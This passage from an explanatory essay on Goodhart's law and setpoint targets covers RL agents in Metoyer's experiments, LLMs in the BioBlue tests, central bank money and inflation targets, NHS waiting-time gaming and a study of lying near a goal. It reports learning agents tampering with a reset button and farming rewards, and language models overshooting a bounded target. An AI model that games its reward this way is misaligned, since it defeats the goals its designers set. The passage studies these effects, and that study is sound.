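| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1, about a tenth of the reward for a quick solution, was enough to get the agents to solve the puzzle again, although they learned more slowly than they did without the button. In a smaller version of the puzzle, Metoyer calculated that an optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. The penalty of 0.01 is just below this threshold, but Metoyer tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show the penalty at which the learning agents stop pressing. Designers also have to recognize tampering to penalize it, which was easy here because tampering was a single known action.

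The success at 0.1 contradicted Metoyer's prediction that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the puzzle at that value. Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. For example, agents learned about as fast when their needs did not grow, contrary to the hypothesis that growing needs would create urgency and speed up learning.

Several other failed predictions concerned farming, which means repeating a rewarded act without making progress, for example by dropping a key and picking it up again. Farming became more common in DoorKey as needs grew faster. Without the reset button, no agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, 9 of 20 did at 1/40, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Metoyer also expected farming in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but no agents were farming by the end of training. A formula for predicting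 how tempting farming would be also failed. Another theory was that agents farm because the habit forms before they first find the goal, but 10 of 20 still farmed when they were started in the goal room early in training.

Like tampering, farming was a failure of learning, because the farmers' total reward from needs was negative. They satisfied their need to grasp but left the other two needs almost completely unmet.

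The cap did prevent farming in one comparison. PPO normally rescales its learning signal in each batch of experience, and Metoyer switched this off in some DoorKey runs. In those runs, no agent with the capped reward farmed. Agents given an uncapped, fixed bonus for every pick-up farmed in all 20 runs and picked up the key about 297 times per episode. A cap can therefore stop one kind of gaming without stopping another. The evidence comes from two simple puzzles and one learning algorithm, and Metoyer did not test whether other settings, such as a different reward for randomness, would prevent the collapse.

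### Language models with one need and with two

Metoyer's agents started with no knowledge of the puzzles, but a language model can read a description of the goal, so it might stop at "enough" without special training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested this with two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

In the simplest test, the model must keep one internal level near a target. At each step it replies with a whole number, the amount of food to eat. The level rises by that amount and also changes at random by between −5 and +3. The model earns one point per unit eaten, but if the level is more than 10 units from the target, it loses ten points for every unit of the gap. The model sees its full history of actions and rewards. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps. A second test has two independent levels, and the model gives two numbers per step.

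Both models mostly succeeded with one level, but with two they repeatedly drove one level far above its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then began to overfeed the second, which was 232 units too high by step 96. In another trial, the model ate more and more. Near the end, when the level was almost 11,000 units above its target, the model ate 325 units in a single step, earning 325 points for eating and losing more than 100,000 for the excess.

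The scores penalized this behaviour heavily and the model could see them, so it was not gaming them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the behaviour to a runaway optimizer that has switched to maximizing one quantity. They suggest several possible causes, including that language models tend to copy their own recent actions and that they learn in training to maximize by default. The experiments do not distinguish between these causes. If copying is the cause, the model may not be pursuing any goal when it overeats.

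Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected example trials to illustrate the kinds of failure and did not report how often each occurred. Both models date from 2024, so these trials are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a bounded target in the instructions does not guarantee bounded behaviour, even when a model can handle one such target well.

### Aiming at a chosen total reward

The agents in Metoyer's experiments maximize a total that happens to have a cap. A designer can instead give an agent a specific total to aim for, such as winning a game by exactly five points. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop methods for goals of this kind in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*.

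Standard reinforcement learning can't handle such a goal, because it normally chooses actions from the current situation alone. A player who needs one more point should act differently from one who already has five, even if the ball is in the same place. The solution is to give the agent a running count, called its stock:

c(t+1) = (c(t) + r(t+1)) / γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the stock adds up the rewards. If it starts at minus the target, here −5, it always equals the agent's points minus the target, so it is zero when the agent has exactly five points. Training then minimizes the expected distance between the final total and the target.

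Suppose an agent has three points and a target of five. It can choose between two certain points and an even chance of zero or ten. The gamble yields five points on average, so a maximizer takes it. A target-matching agent takes the two certain points because they bring it exactly to its target, while the gamble would leave it with 3 or 13 points, an average distance of 5 from the target.

The agent also has to keep track of the whole distribution of possible totals, because a certain five has the same average as an even chance of zero or ten. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their methods work for the expected absolute distance in tasks of limited length and in endless tasks with discounting. For squared distance, their proof covers only tasks of limited length. They also trained a single agent to play the video game Pong, using the starting stock to set its target score, and the agent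 could obtain various scores within a range.

The stock includes every reward, however the agent obtained it, so the agent still benefits from faking points until it reaches five, as with other interior targets. The agent also has a reason to seek certainty, since a narrower spread of outcomes around the target lowers the expected distance from it.

### Sweeteners, cocaine and moving setpoints

Animals can't measure the nutrients in food as they eat, so they have to estimate them. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain calculates reward from taste and smell, using them as a proxy for the food's effect on the body. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. It also fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to press a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, even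 though both quenched their thirst.

Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward for eating it. If each portion raises the internal level by K and the drive is the squared gap, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T / (2K) or using a sensor that reads T / (2K) too low, so the animal eats as if it were hungrier than it is. The bonus also removes the cap on total reward, because each portion adds T and no later loss cancels it.

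Cocaine may affect both the measured level and the setpoint. In the model from *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017), each dose quickly raises an internal quantity that the brain regulates, probably related to dopamine activity. This closes the gap to the setpoint, so the dose is rewarding. But each dose also raises the setpoint slightly, and the setpoint takes a long time without the drug to come down.

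The model reproduces the results of a well-known experiment with rats. Rats that could give themselves cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and stable. Rats with six hours of access took more and more, until their intake was 200 percent higher than that of the one-hour rats. In the model, 23 hours without cocaine are enough for the setpoint to recover, but 18 hours are not. Maintaining a higher level of cocaine in the body takes more of the drug, because the body removes it faster when there is more of it. The model also caps the setpoint, so intake can't escalate forever.

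Keramati and colleagues tested a prediction that separates their model from earlier setpoint models, in which an animal takes another dose as soon as its level falls below the setpoint. In their model, the animal waits until a full dose would bring it close to the setpoint again. If the dose is then reduced without warning, the first small dose leaves the animal well short, so it should take several in quick succession. When the researchers cut the dose to an eighth, 21 rats responded with a short burst of doses. This supports the model's account of how rats regulate their intake, but it isn't direct evidence that the setpoint moves. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) describes setpoint models as one of three broad families of computational theory. In the other two, drugs are overvalued economic goods or disturb the brain's learning.

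Rats can also face a penalty for each dose, as Metoyer's agents did. When experimenters paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups of rats soon took less cocaine. After the shocks stopped, the rats with a history of six-hour access quickly returned to their old intake, while those with one-hour access were still taking less three sessions later. In the model, the raised setpoint leaves the six-hour rats with a gap large enough to make them try the lever again, so they discover that the shocks have ended.

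## Money-supply and inflation targets in Britain

The banks, firms and households that produce a central bank's readings may change their behaviour once the central bank has a target, whereas a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor gives off the same heat whatever the setpoint. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed this problem in the 1970s, while British officials were trying to keep the growth of the money supply at a stated figure. Goodhart's law therefore began as an observation about targets, since the officials wanted to hit a figure, not to make money growth as high or as low as possible.

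### The 1972 target and Goodhart's remark

If people hold money in a stable proportion to their incomes, a central bank that controls the money supply also controls spending and eventually prices. Here the proxy U is money growth, and the true value V is low, stable inflation.

Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, traces Goodhart's remark to an attempt to apply this theory. Goodhart was the main author of a 1970 report by a Bank study group, which had found the link between money and incomes to be fairly stable. In 1971 the government abolished its ceilings on bank lending and planned to control money through interest rates instead. The next year it announced that it wanted the economy to grow by 5 percent. According to the Bank's equations, this would require M3, a broad measure that includes cash and most bank deposits, to grow by 20 percent. Officials turned that forecast into an unpublished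 target, but M3 grew by 27 percent. They set a limit of 15 percent for the following year, and M3 grew by 25 percent.

One reason was that higher interest rates could make M3 grow faster. As the Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) explains, the rates banks charged on overdrafts lagged behind the rates they paid on large deposits. When rates rose, a company with good credit could sometimes borrow on overdraft, deposit the money at a higher rate and keep the difference. This "round tripping" added to M3 without any extra spending. It is an example of the causal mechanism, because trying to control the proxy changed how it related to the goal.

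Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Central banks had tended to choose whichever measure of money had the most stable past relationship with incomes, and by 1975 that relationship seemed to have broken down most severely for the measures they had chosen.

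Part of that pattern could be regression to the mean, because the measure with the best past record probably owed some of that record to luck. Goodhart's observation alone isn't enough to distinguish this effect from a change in behaviour.

### Sterling M3, 1976 to 1987

Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor (finance minister), published a money target in July 1976. By the end of that year it applied to sterling M3, which consists of cash and the sterling bank deposits of UK residents. The Bank of England's economists already knew they had no reliable equation linking broad money to incomes. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010), written by a former Bank economist, describes the target as a device for restraining government spending. In 1975 one of the Bank's directors had hoped that a public target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck".

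The target also lacked a control rule like a thermostat's. Hotson reports that officials had no formula for how far to raise interest rates when money growth strayed from the target. They had to either act or give the financial markets a credible reason for not acting.

Margaret Thatcher's government made the targets more prominent. In March 1980 it published a four-year plan in which the target range would fall from 7–11 percent to 4–8 percent. The results for selected years were:

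| Period | Measure | Target growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | M3 | 20% | 27% |
| 1973/74 | M3 | at most 15% | 25% |
| 1976/77 | Sterling M3 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977/78 | Sterling M3 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978/79 | Sterling M3 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1980/81 | Sterling M3 | 7–11% | about 20% |
| 1986/87 | Sterling M3 | 11–15% | 19% |

The 1980/81 figure is from the Bank of England's *Economic commentary*, and the 1986/87 figure is from a ministerial answer in Hansard (1987), the record of Parliament.

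While sterling M3 was overshooting in 1980, the economy was in its worst recession for decades. Inflation fell from 21.9 percent in May 1980 to 12.6 percent in March 1981. The Bank's Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared sterling M3 to a garden thermometer. As Hotson recalls it, someone who sees frost on the trees while the thermometer shows warmth should conclude that the thermometer is broken. The government cut interest rates in July and November, although money growth was far above the range.

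A controller that strictly followed the target would have raised interest rates and deepened the recession. Officials avoided this because they looked at other evidence, such as the exchange rate and company finances. In 1985, according to Hansard, the government again refused to tighten policy just to bring sterling M3 back into range.

In the lecture *Financial change and broad money* (1986), Bank of England Governor Robin Leigh-Pemberton acknowledged that the authorities had met only two of the last six annual targets for broad money, one of them after raising the range. Inflation had nevertheless fallen to about 3 percent. The ratio of national income to broad money had risen for most of the years from 1945 to 1979, but had fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. Leigh-Pemberton attributed the fall to stronger competition among banks and building societies, which let people borrow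 more easily and earn more on their deposits, so they held more money for reasons unrelated to future spending. The government dropped its target for broad money in 1987.

### The corset on bank deposits

From 1973 to 1980 the Bank of England also tried, on and off, to limit deposit growth directly. Its scheme, nicknamed the corset, set a growth limit for each bank's interest-bearing deposits. A bank that exceeded its limit had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest. From late 1974 it had to deposit 5 percent of any excess up to 3 percent over the limit, 25 percent of the part between 3 and 5 percent, and 50 percent of anything beyond that.

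At the top rate, 50 pence of each extra pound that a bank took in went to the Bank of England, leaving 50 pence to lend. If the bank paid its depositor 16 percent, it had to charge a borrower 32 percent to break even.

Banks could often avoid the penalty without reducing credit. Suppose a company wanted to borrow £1 million. Normally the bank would take a deposit of that amount from an investor and lend it on. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill, which is a promise to pay on a certain date. The bank would guarantee the bill for a fee, and the investor would buy it directly. The company would get its money and the investor would hold an asset almost as safe and liquid as a deposit, but the transaction would add nothing to the bank's deposits or to sterling M3.

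The Bank of England estimates that such bills held outside the banking system grew from £150 million in early 1978 to almost £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. After the corset ended, they fell below £500 million. Banks found other methods too:

- They relabelled some of their loans to discount houses, which traded in short-term bills, from repayable "at call" to "not at call". This lowered the deposit total on which the Bank calculated penalties.
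- Some appear to have persuaded customers to borrow elsewhere over the monthly reporting day.
- When they expected the corset to return, they built up deposits in advance to get a higher base. The Bank responded by backdating the base period.

In October 1979 the government abolished its controls on moving money abroad, so banks could also book deposits offshore. It ended the corset the following June, and sterling M3 rose by about 5 percent in a single month as business returned. Geoffrey Howe, the finance minister, told Parliament that the corset had only made the published figures "artificially low" (Hansard, 1981). The Bank of England, by contrast, credits the scheme with reducing competition for large deposits, but thinks people could probably develop close substitutes for money under any definition.

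Gaming explains only a small part of the 1980/81 overshoot. Sterling M3 grew by 20 percent in the year to February 1981, or about 17.5 percent after the Bank's adjustment for business returning from outside the banking system. The top of the target range was 11 percent, so the returning business accounts for about 2.5 of the 9 percentage points of overshoot. Most of the rest came from changes in borrowing and saving that had little to do with evading the rules.

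### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas gave a formal reason for such breakdowns. People's decisions depend on what they expect the authorities to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

For a simple example, suppose that output rises above its normal level only when money growth is higher than people expected:

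y = 0.5 · (m − mᵉ)

Here y is the output gap (the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level), m is money growth and mᵉ is expected money growth. If money growth has varied randomly around 5 percent, people expect 5 percent, and past data fit the equation y = 0.5 · (m − 5). A policymaker who trusts that equation will predict that money growth of 9 percent will raise output to 2 percent above normal. But once 9 percent becomes the policy, workers and firms expect it and plan for it, so the gain is 0.5 · (9 − 9) = 0, even though nobody has cheated or tampered with the data.

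Goodhart regards this as the core of Goodhart's law but thinks the law also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. The corset is an example. Needham reports that its designers knew it had only a cosmetic effect on the money figures.

A statistical relationship can also disappear because control works well. The economist Milton Friedman illustrated this in 2003 with a thermostat. In a house kept at 21 degrees all winter, the heater uses more fuel on cold days. Fuel use and indoor temperature are then uncorrelated, even though the fuel keeps the house warm. The loss of a correlation therefore doesn't prove that a target has failed.

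### A target for inflation itself

In September 1992 Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had limited movements in the pound's value. A few weeks later the government adopted a target for inflation itself, a range of 1 to 4 percent, measured by the retail price index excluding mortgage interest. Higher interest rates increase mortgage payments, so including them would have pushed the index up at first whenever the authorities raised rates to reduce inflation.

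The government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997. Since December 2003 the target has been 2 percent inflation, measured by the consumer price index. The Treasury's remit makes the target symmetric, so inflation below 2 percent is considered as bad as inflation the same distance above it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do. The remit also requires the Bank to support growth and employment, as long as this is consistent with price stability.

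Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, expressed such a policy as a loss to minimize in *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (1997):

L = ½ · [(π − π*)² + λ · y²]

Here π is inflation, π* is the target, y is the output gap and λ is the weight on output. The loss is the same kind of quadratic penalty that engineers use for a controller, so it rises whether inflation is above or below the target.

Suppose that a rise in energy prices pushes inflation to 5 percent while output is at its normal level. The Bank can reduce inflation by raising interest rates, but each 1 percent of lost output lowers inflation by only half a point, so π = 5 + 0.5 · y. With a target of 2 and λ = 0.5, the choices include:

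| Response | Output gap | Inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 5% | 4.5 |
| Reduce output by 2% | −2% | 4% | 3 |
| Return to target at once | −6% | 2% | 9 |

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives y = −2, so the middle option is best. A bank that follows this rule will deliberately miss its target for a while after such a shock.

If the squared inflation term is replaced with an instruction to make inflation as low as possible, the loss becomes π + ½ · λ · y². The best output gap is then −1 percent whatever the rate of inflation, so the bank would hold output below normal indefinitely, even when prices were already falling. The symmetric target gives the bank a reason to stop, because it also penalises inflation that is too low.

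### Inflation-forecast targeting

Changes in interest rates take a year or two to have most of their effect on inflation. A central bank that reacted only to current inflation would therefore keep raising rates after it had raised them enough, much as a thermostat overshoots in a room that heats slowly. To avoid this, Svensson proposed that the bank set rates so that its inflation forecast matches the target.

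In Svensson's model, a change in interest rates affects output after one year and inflation after two. If the central bank puts no weight on output, it sets the interest rate so that the two-year inflation forecast equals the target. If it puts some weight on output, it closes the gap between forecast inflation and the target more gradually. For example, if the target is 2 percent, the one-year forecast is 4 percent and the bank closes half the gap each year, the two-year forecast should be 3 percent.

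Forecasters can still use money growth, along with wages, the exchange rate and anything else that helps to predict inflation. When one of these stops being a reliable guide, they can give it less weight without abandoning the target. Richardson did this informally when he trusted other evidence over the money figures. However, the method has a weakness that a money target lacks, because the Bank produces the forecast itself. A committee reluctant to raise interest rates could favour optimistic assumptions, and outsiders would not see the error in the inflation figures for about two years.

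### Who can change the index?

The inflation target has led to much less gaming than the corset did, for at least three plausible reasons. First, inflation is closer than money growth to what the public wants, so there are fewer uncertain links between hitting the target and achieving that goal. Second, the Office for National Statistics compiles the index, and the Bank cannot alter it. Third, no regulated firm earns a reward or pays a penalty based on the index. Under the corset, each bank could reduce its own penalty by relabelling deposits, but a supermarket that disguised a price rise would hardly change national inflation and would gain nothing from doing so.

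The government can still influence measured inflation. In October 2022 it began to subsidize household energy bills, and its fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, estimated that this lowered the peak of inflation by 2.5 percentage points. Households did pay less, so the government was not tampering with the figure, but much of the cost moved from energy bills to public borrowing, which the index does not include.

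Argentina shows what can happen when the statistics office is not independent. In early 2007 the government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index and took control of how the office calculated it. The economist Alberto Cavallo tested the official figures in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) by collecting prices from supermarket websites. From late 2007 to early 2011, online prices rose by about 20 percent a year, while the official index rose by about 8 percent. The same method came close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so the use of online prices is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina.

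This was tampering, since officials changed the recorded inflation rate rather than prices. It also saved the government money, because Argentina had issued bonds whose value rose with the official index. Over four years, inflation of 20 percent a year would have raised such a bond's value by 107 percent, but the official rate of 8 percent raised it by only 36 percent. Investors lost about a third of what the government owed them in real terms. In 2011 the government fined private economists who published higher estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data. A new government began to rebuild the statistics office at the end of 2015.

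Argentina's manipulation of its inflation figures shows that an index can be close to the final goal and still be unsafe if people who benefit from a low figure control the calculation. It does not show that targets cause tampering, because Argentina had no formal inflation target when the manipulation began. Britain also has a large stock of index-linked debt, which creates a similar financial temptation, so the separation of its statistics office is important.

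### The record of inflation targeting

British inflation was low and steady for the first fifteen years of the target. The Governor did not have to write an open letter until April 2007, when inflation reached 3.1 percent. But inflation fell in many countries over this period, including some without targets. In *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2003), Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets with thirteen that had not. Inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also started higher there, and countries with unusually bad inflation tend to improve anyway. After allowing for this, Ball and Sheridan found no evidence that targeting had improved performance.

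Expectations provide better evidence for targeting. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson studied bond prices in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010). Before the Bank gained control of interest rates in 1997, economic news moved the long-term inflation compensation that British investors required. Afterwards it largely stopped doing so, but news still had an effect in the United States, which had no formal target at the time. This suggests that British investors had come to trust the target, although the study cannot fully separate the target's effect from that of the Bank's independence, which coincided with the change.

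The largest test of the inflation target came after the pandemic, when inflation rose above 2 percent in 2021, reached 11.1 percent in October 2022 and returned to target only in May 2024. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1 percent to 5.25 percent between December 2021 and August 2023. Its inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low. In August 2021, for example, it expected inflation to peak at about 4 percent. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, reviewed the Bank's methods in 2024. He found serious weaknesses in its forecasting software and models, but also that other central banks had made errors of similar size.

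Energy prices and disrupted supply caused much of the rise, and Svensson's loss function would have allowed some overshoot as a result. Forecasts that were too low also delayed the policy response, and the loss function does not justify that error. Inflation rose again, to 3.8 percent in summer 2025, and was 3.0 percent in January 2026. Between August 2021 and January 2026, it was at or below 2 percent in only three months. A run of shocks that raised inflation could produce this record under a symmetric target, but so could a committee that was more willing to let inflation overshoot than to lose output.

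## Hospital waiting-time targets and pay for reaching a quota

English hospitals, unlike the Bank of England, record the figures on which the government judges them. Their best-known target is the four-hour target for emergency departments, which the National Health Service (NHS) calls A&E (accident and emergency). It is one-sided, unlike the inflation target, because a patient who leaves A&E after two hours counts the same as one who leaves after three hours and 59 minutes.

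### The four-hour rule

An A&E department has four hours from a patient's arrival to admit them to a ward, transfer them to another hospital or send them home. The government announced this limit in 2000 and, from 2004, required hospitals to meet it for 98 percent of patients. It lowered the requirement to 95 percent in November 2010.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes strong incentives to comply with the target. Managers whose hospitals kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95 percent in any week was fined about $300 for every patient who had stayed too long, but earned only $140 on average for treating a patient.

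The rule therefore has one threshold for each patient and another for the hospital. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients in a week, it owes nothing for 50 long stays. With 51, its rate falls to 94.9 percent and it owes 51 × $300 = $15,300. A 52nd long stay adds $300.

Gruber and colleagues examined 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rises sharply just before the four-hour mark and drops immediately after it. Economists use the term "bunching" for this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold. Records from a large American hospital show no spike at four hours.

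### Three patients and one spare hour

Suppose three patients are on course to leave after 3 hours 50 minutes, 4 hours 10 minutes and 9 hours, and the staff have spare time to shorten one of these stays by an hour. Suppose also that the harm from waiting grows with the square of the hours waited, so the ninth hour does more harm than the fourth. The harm figures below are in arbitrary units.

| What the staff do | Recorded as within four hours | True average stay | Harm |
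|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 3 | 5h40 | 113 |
| Speed up the 3h50 patient | 1 of 3 | 5h20 | 106 |
| Speed up the 4h10 patient | 2 of 3 | 5h20 | 106 |
| Speed up the 9h patient | 1 of 3 | 5h20 | 96 |
| Record 4h10 as 3h55 | 2 of 3 | 5h40 | 113 |

Helping the nine-hour patient does the most good but doesn't change the score. Only helping the 4h10 patient can improve it, and falsifying that patient's recorded wait by 15 minutes improves it as much as an hour of real effort. Someone would have to falsify the nine-hour patient's record by five hours to bring it under the limit, which is harder to explain if anyone checks.

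The target score is 1 for a stay of up to four hours and 0 for anything longer, so a small change in a patient's stay affects the score only near the four-hour limit. In Svensson's model of inflation targeting, the penalty is squared, so its slope grows with the distance from the target. If a hospital's penalty were the square of the hours beyond four, shortening the nine-hour stay by an hour would cut the penalty from 25 to 16, while bringing the 4h10 patient under the limit would cut it by only 0.03. Staff would then have a strong reason to help the patient who had waited longest. They would also have a strong reason to shorten that patient's recorded stay, so misreporting would shift to the longest stays rather than stop.

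Long waits appear to be dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients treated in England between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving. But once a patient has waited more than four hours, the target gives staff no further reason to hurry.

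### Gaming in the early 2000s

The four-hour limit was part of a wider system. From 2001 the government published star ratings for English hospitals and ambulance services, based mainly on a few key targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this regime "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23 percent of A&E patients stayed longer than four hours, but by spring 2004 only 5.3 percent did. Waits for planned hospital treatment also fell. By March 2003 almost nobody on England's waiting list had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Those countries did not use star ratings, so they serve as a rough control group.

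Some of the improvement existed only in the records. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of A&E patients left within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said that they had. Bevan and Hood collect evidence of several tactics:

- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured their performance.
- Some kept patients in ambulances outside the building until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. This tied up ambulances that other patients needed.
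- A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some services managed only 40 percent. By the end of 2002/03, the worst reached almost 70 percent. But inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. The number of responses in an accurate record falls unevenly as the minutes pass, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few responses just after it. Services also had some freedom to decide which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they classed that way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

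Critics also alleged that some services moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. Unlike a false entry, this would change real response times. More calls would meet the limit, but rural patients, who were already furthest from help, would wait longer.

Waiting lists for planned treatment had similar problems. In 2001, auditors reported that nine NHS organizations had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting almost 6,000 patient records. Some adjustments were mistakes by junior staff, but others appeared to be deliberate. Spot checks at 41 organizations in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three.

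Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) argued that targets had brought real improvements in care.

### Shorter stays and fewer deaths

The government applied the four-hour rule to all of England at once, and no systematic records of A&E stays exist from before 2004. Gruber and colleagues therefore had no control group or baseline, so they used the bunching to estimate the effect.

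They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts below 180 minutes and above 400, where they assumed that the target had no effect. They used the curve between those limits to estimate when patients would have left without the four-hour incentive. They chose the upper limit of 400 minutes so that the number of extra patients leaving before four hours matched the number missing afterwards.

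By this estimate, the target shortened the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those between the two limits. For patients who left within four hours only because of the target, the average stay fell by 59 minutes.

Estimating the effect on deaths takes another step. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the death rate among those who leave before four hours, even if the move harms nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of the patients leaving in the hour before the mark would have done so anyway and have a death rate of 2.5 percent. The other 40 percent would have stayed longer and have a death rate of 3.5 percent. The expected rate for the mixture is

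0.6 · 2.5 + 0.4 · 3.5 = 2.9 percent

Gruber and colleagues found that the target reduced the share of these patients who died within 30 days from about 2.9 percent to 2.5 percent, a reduction of about 14 percent. Deaths within a year fell by about 3 percent.

The calculation assumes that the patients who left early were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to characteristics that the target cannot change. They found no significant difference in age or in the share who came by ambulance. The patients who left early had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

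Most of the recorded departures before four hours seem to have been real. If staff had entered convenient times instead of the actual ones, some final digits would appear too often, and by this test less than 1 percent of records looked wrong. But hospitals also met the target by admitting patients. The target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 percent, without a significant increase in procedures or in nights spent in hospital. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of the extra admissions were placeholders, made to stop the waiting-time clock. The extra admissions increased the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent.

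The extra admissions probably did not cause the fall in deaths. Among 36 groups of diagnoses, those with the largest cuts in waiting also had the largest falls in deaths, but admissions rose no more in those groups than in the others. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much as on other days. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists stress that these comparisons are not causal, although they consider the evidence that shorter waits reduced deaths strong.

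Staff did concentrate on patients close to the four-hour limit. When many patients were approaching it, new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer. New arrivals with simpler problems did not wait longer, which supports the assumption that the target did not affect short stays.

This study shows that a rule can distort medical decisions and still leave patients better off on average. It does not refute the findings of Bevan and Hood, whose evidence comes from a decade earlier and covers other kinds of gaming. The study's records measure waiting time from when a patient enters the department, so they leave out time spent in an ambulance outside. The estimate also holds staffing and equipment constant, so it leaves out whatever hospitals gained or lost by reorganizing to meet the target.

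### The target in 2026

According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), 95 percent remains the official standard, but the NHS last met it nationally in 2013–14. Performance fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23 and had recovered to 74.9 percent by 2025–26. Since 2023, NHS England, the body that runs the service, has set lower interim targets, and the latest is 85 percent by 2028–29. In September 2026, NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) reported record numbers of patients seen within four hours, but this did not mean a record share, because more patients came.

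The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines the government's pledge to restore an 18-week standard for planned treatment by July 2029. The standard sets a threshold, like the limits that hospitals gamed in 2001 and 2002, so a patient near 18 weeks affects the figures more than one who has already waited a year.

### False claims just short of a goal

Researchers can rarely tell from a hospital's records who lied, but in a laboratory they can compare what people did with what they reported. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 students to make words from seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. They divided the students into three groups. The first was told only to do its best. The second had a goal of nine words per round, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. Both groups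 received a flat $10. Students in the third group had the same goal and could keep $2 from an envelope of cash for each round in which they reached it.

The students then checked their own words and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made at least nine. They believed nobody could connect their claims with their work, but a further round had given each student a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match the two without learning anyone's name.

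| Group | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight words |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal, flat pay | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal, $2 per success | 30.2% | 48% |

Students tended to lie when they fell just short of the goal, much as hospital departures clustered just before four hours. Students with a goal who lied in some rounds and told the truth in others had made an average of 7.5 words when they lied and 5 when they honestly reported missing the goal. Money does not fully explain the lying, since students with a goal and flat pay had no financial reason to lie. However, the difference between that group and the students told to do their best was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the further increase among students paid for reaching the goal was not significant.

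Only one student in the paid group took a dollar for a round that they had reported as a failure. The others who took unearned money first claimed that they had reached the goal.

Later experiments on goals have had mixed results. *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior* (Keith, 2018) repeated and extended another American experiment with 101 participants, and did not find the expected effect on unethical behaviour. With so few people spread over several conditions, the study could have missed a moderate effect. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) found that difficult goals for results increased cheating, while goals for learning reduced it without lowering performance.

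### Target pay, piece rates and tournaments

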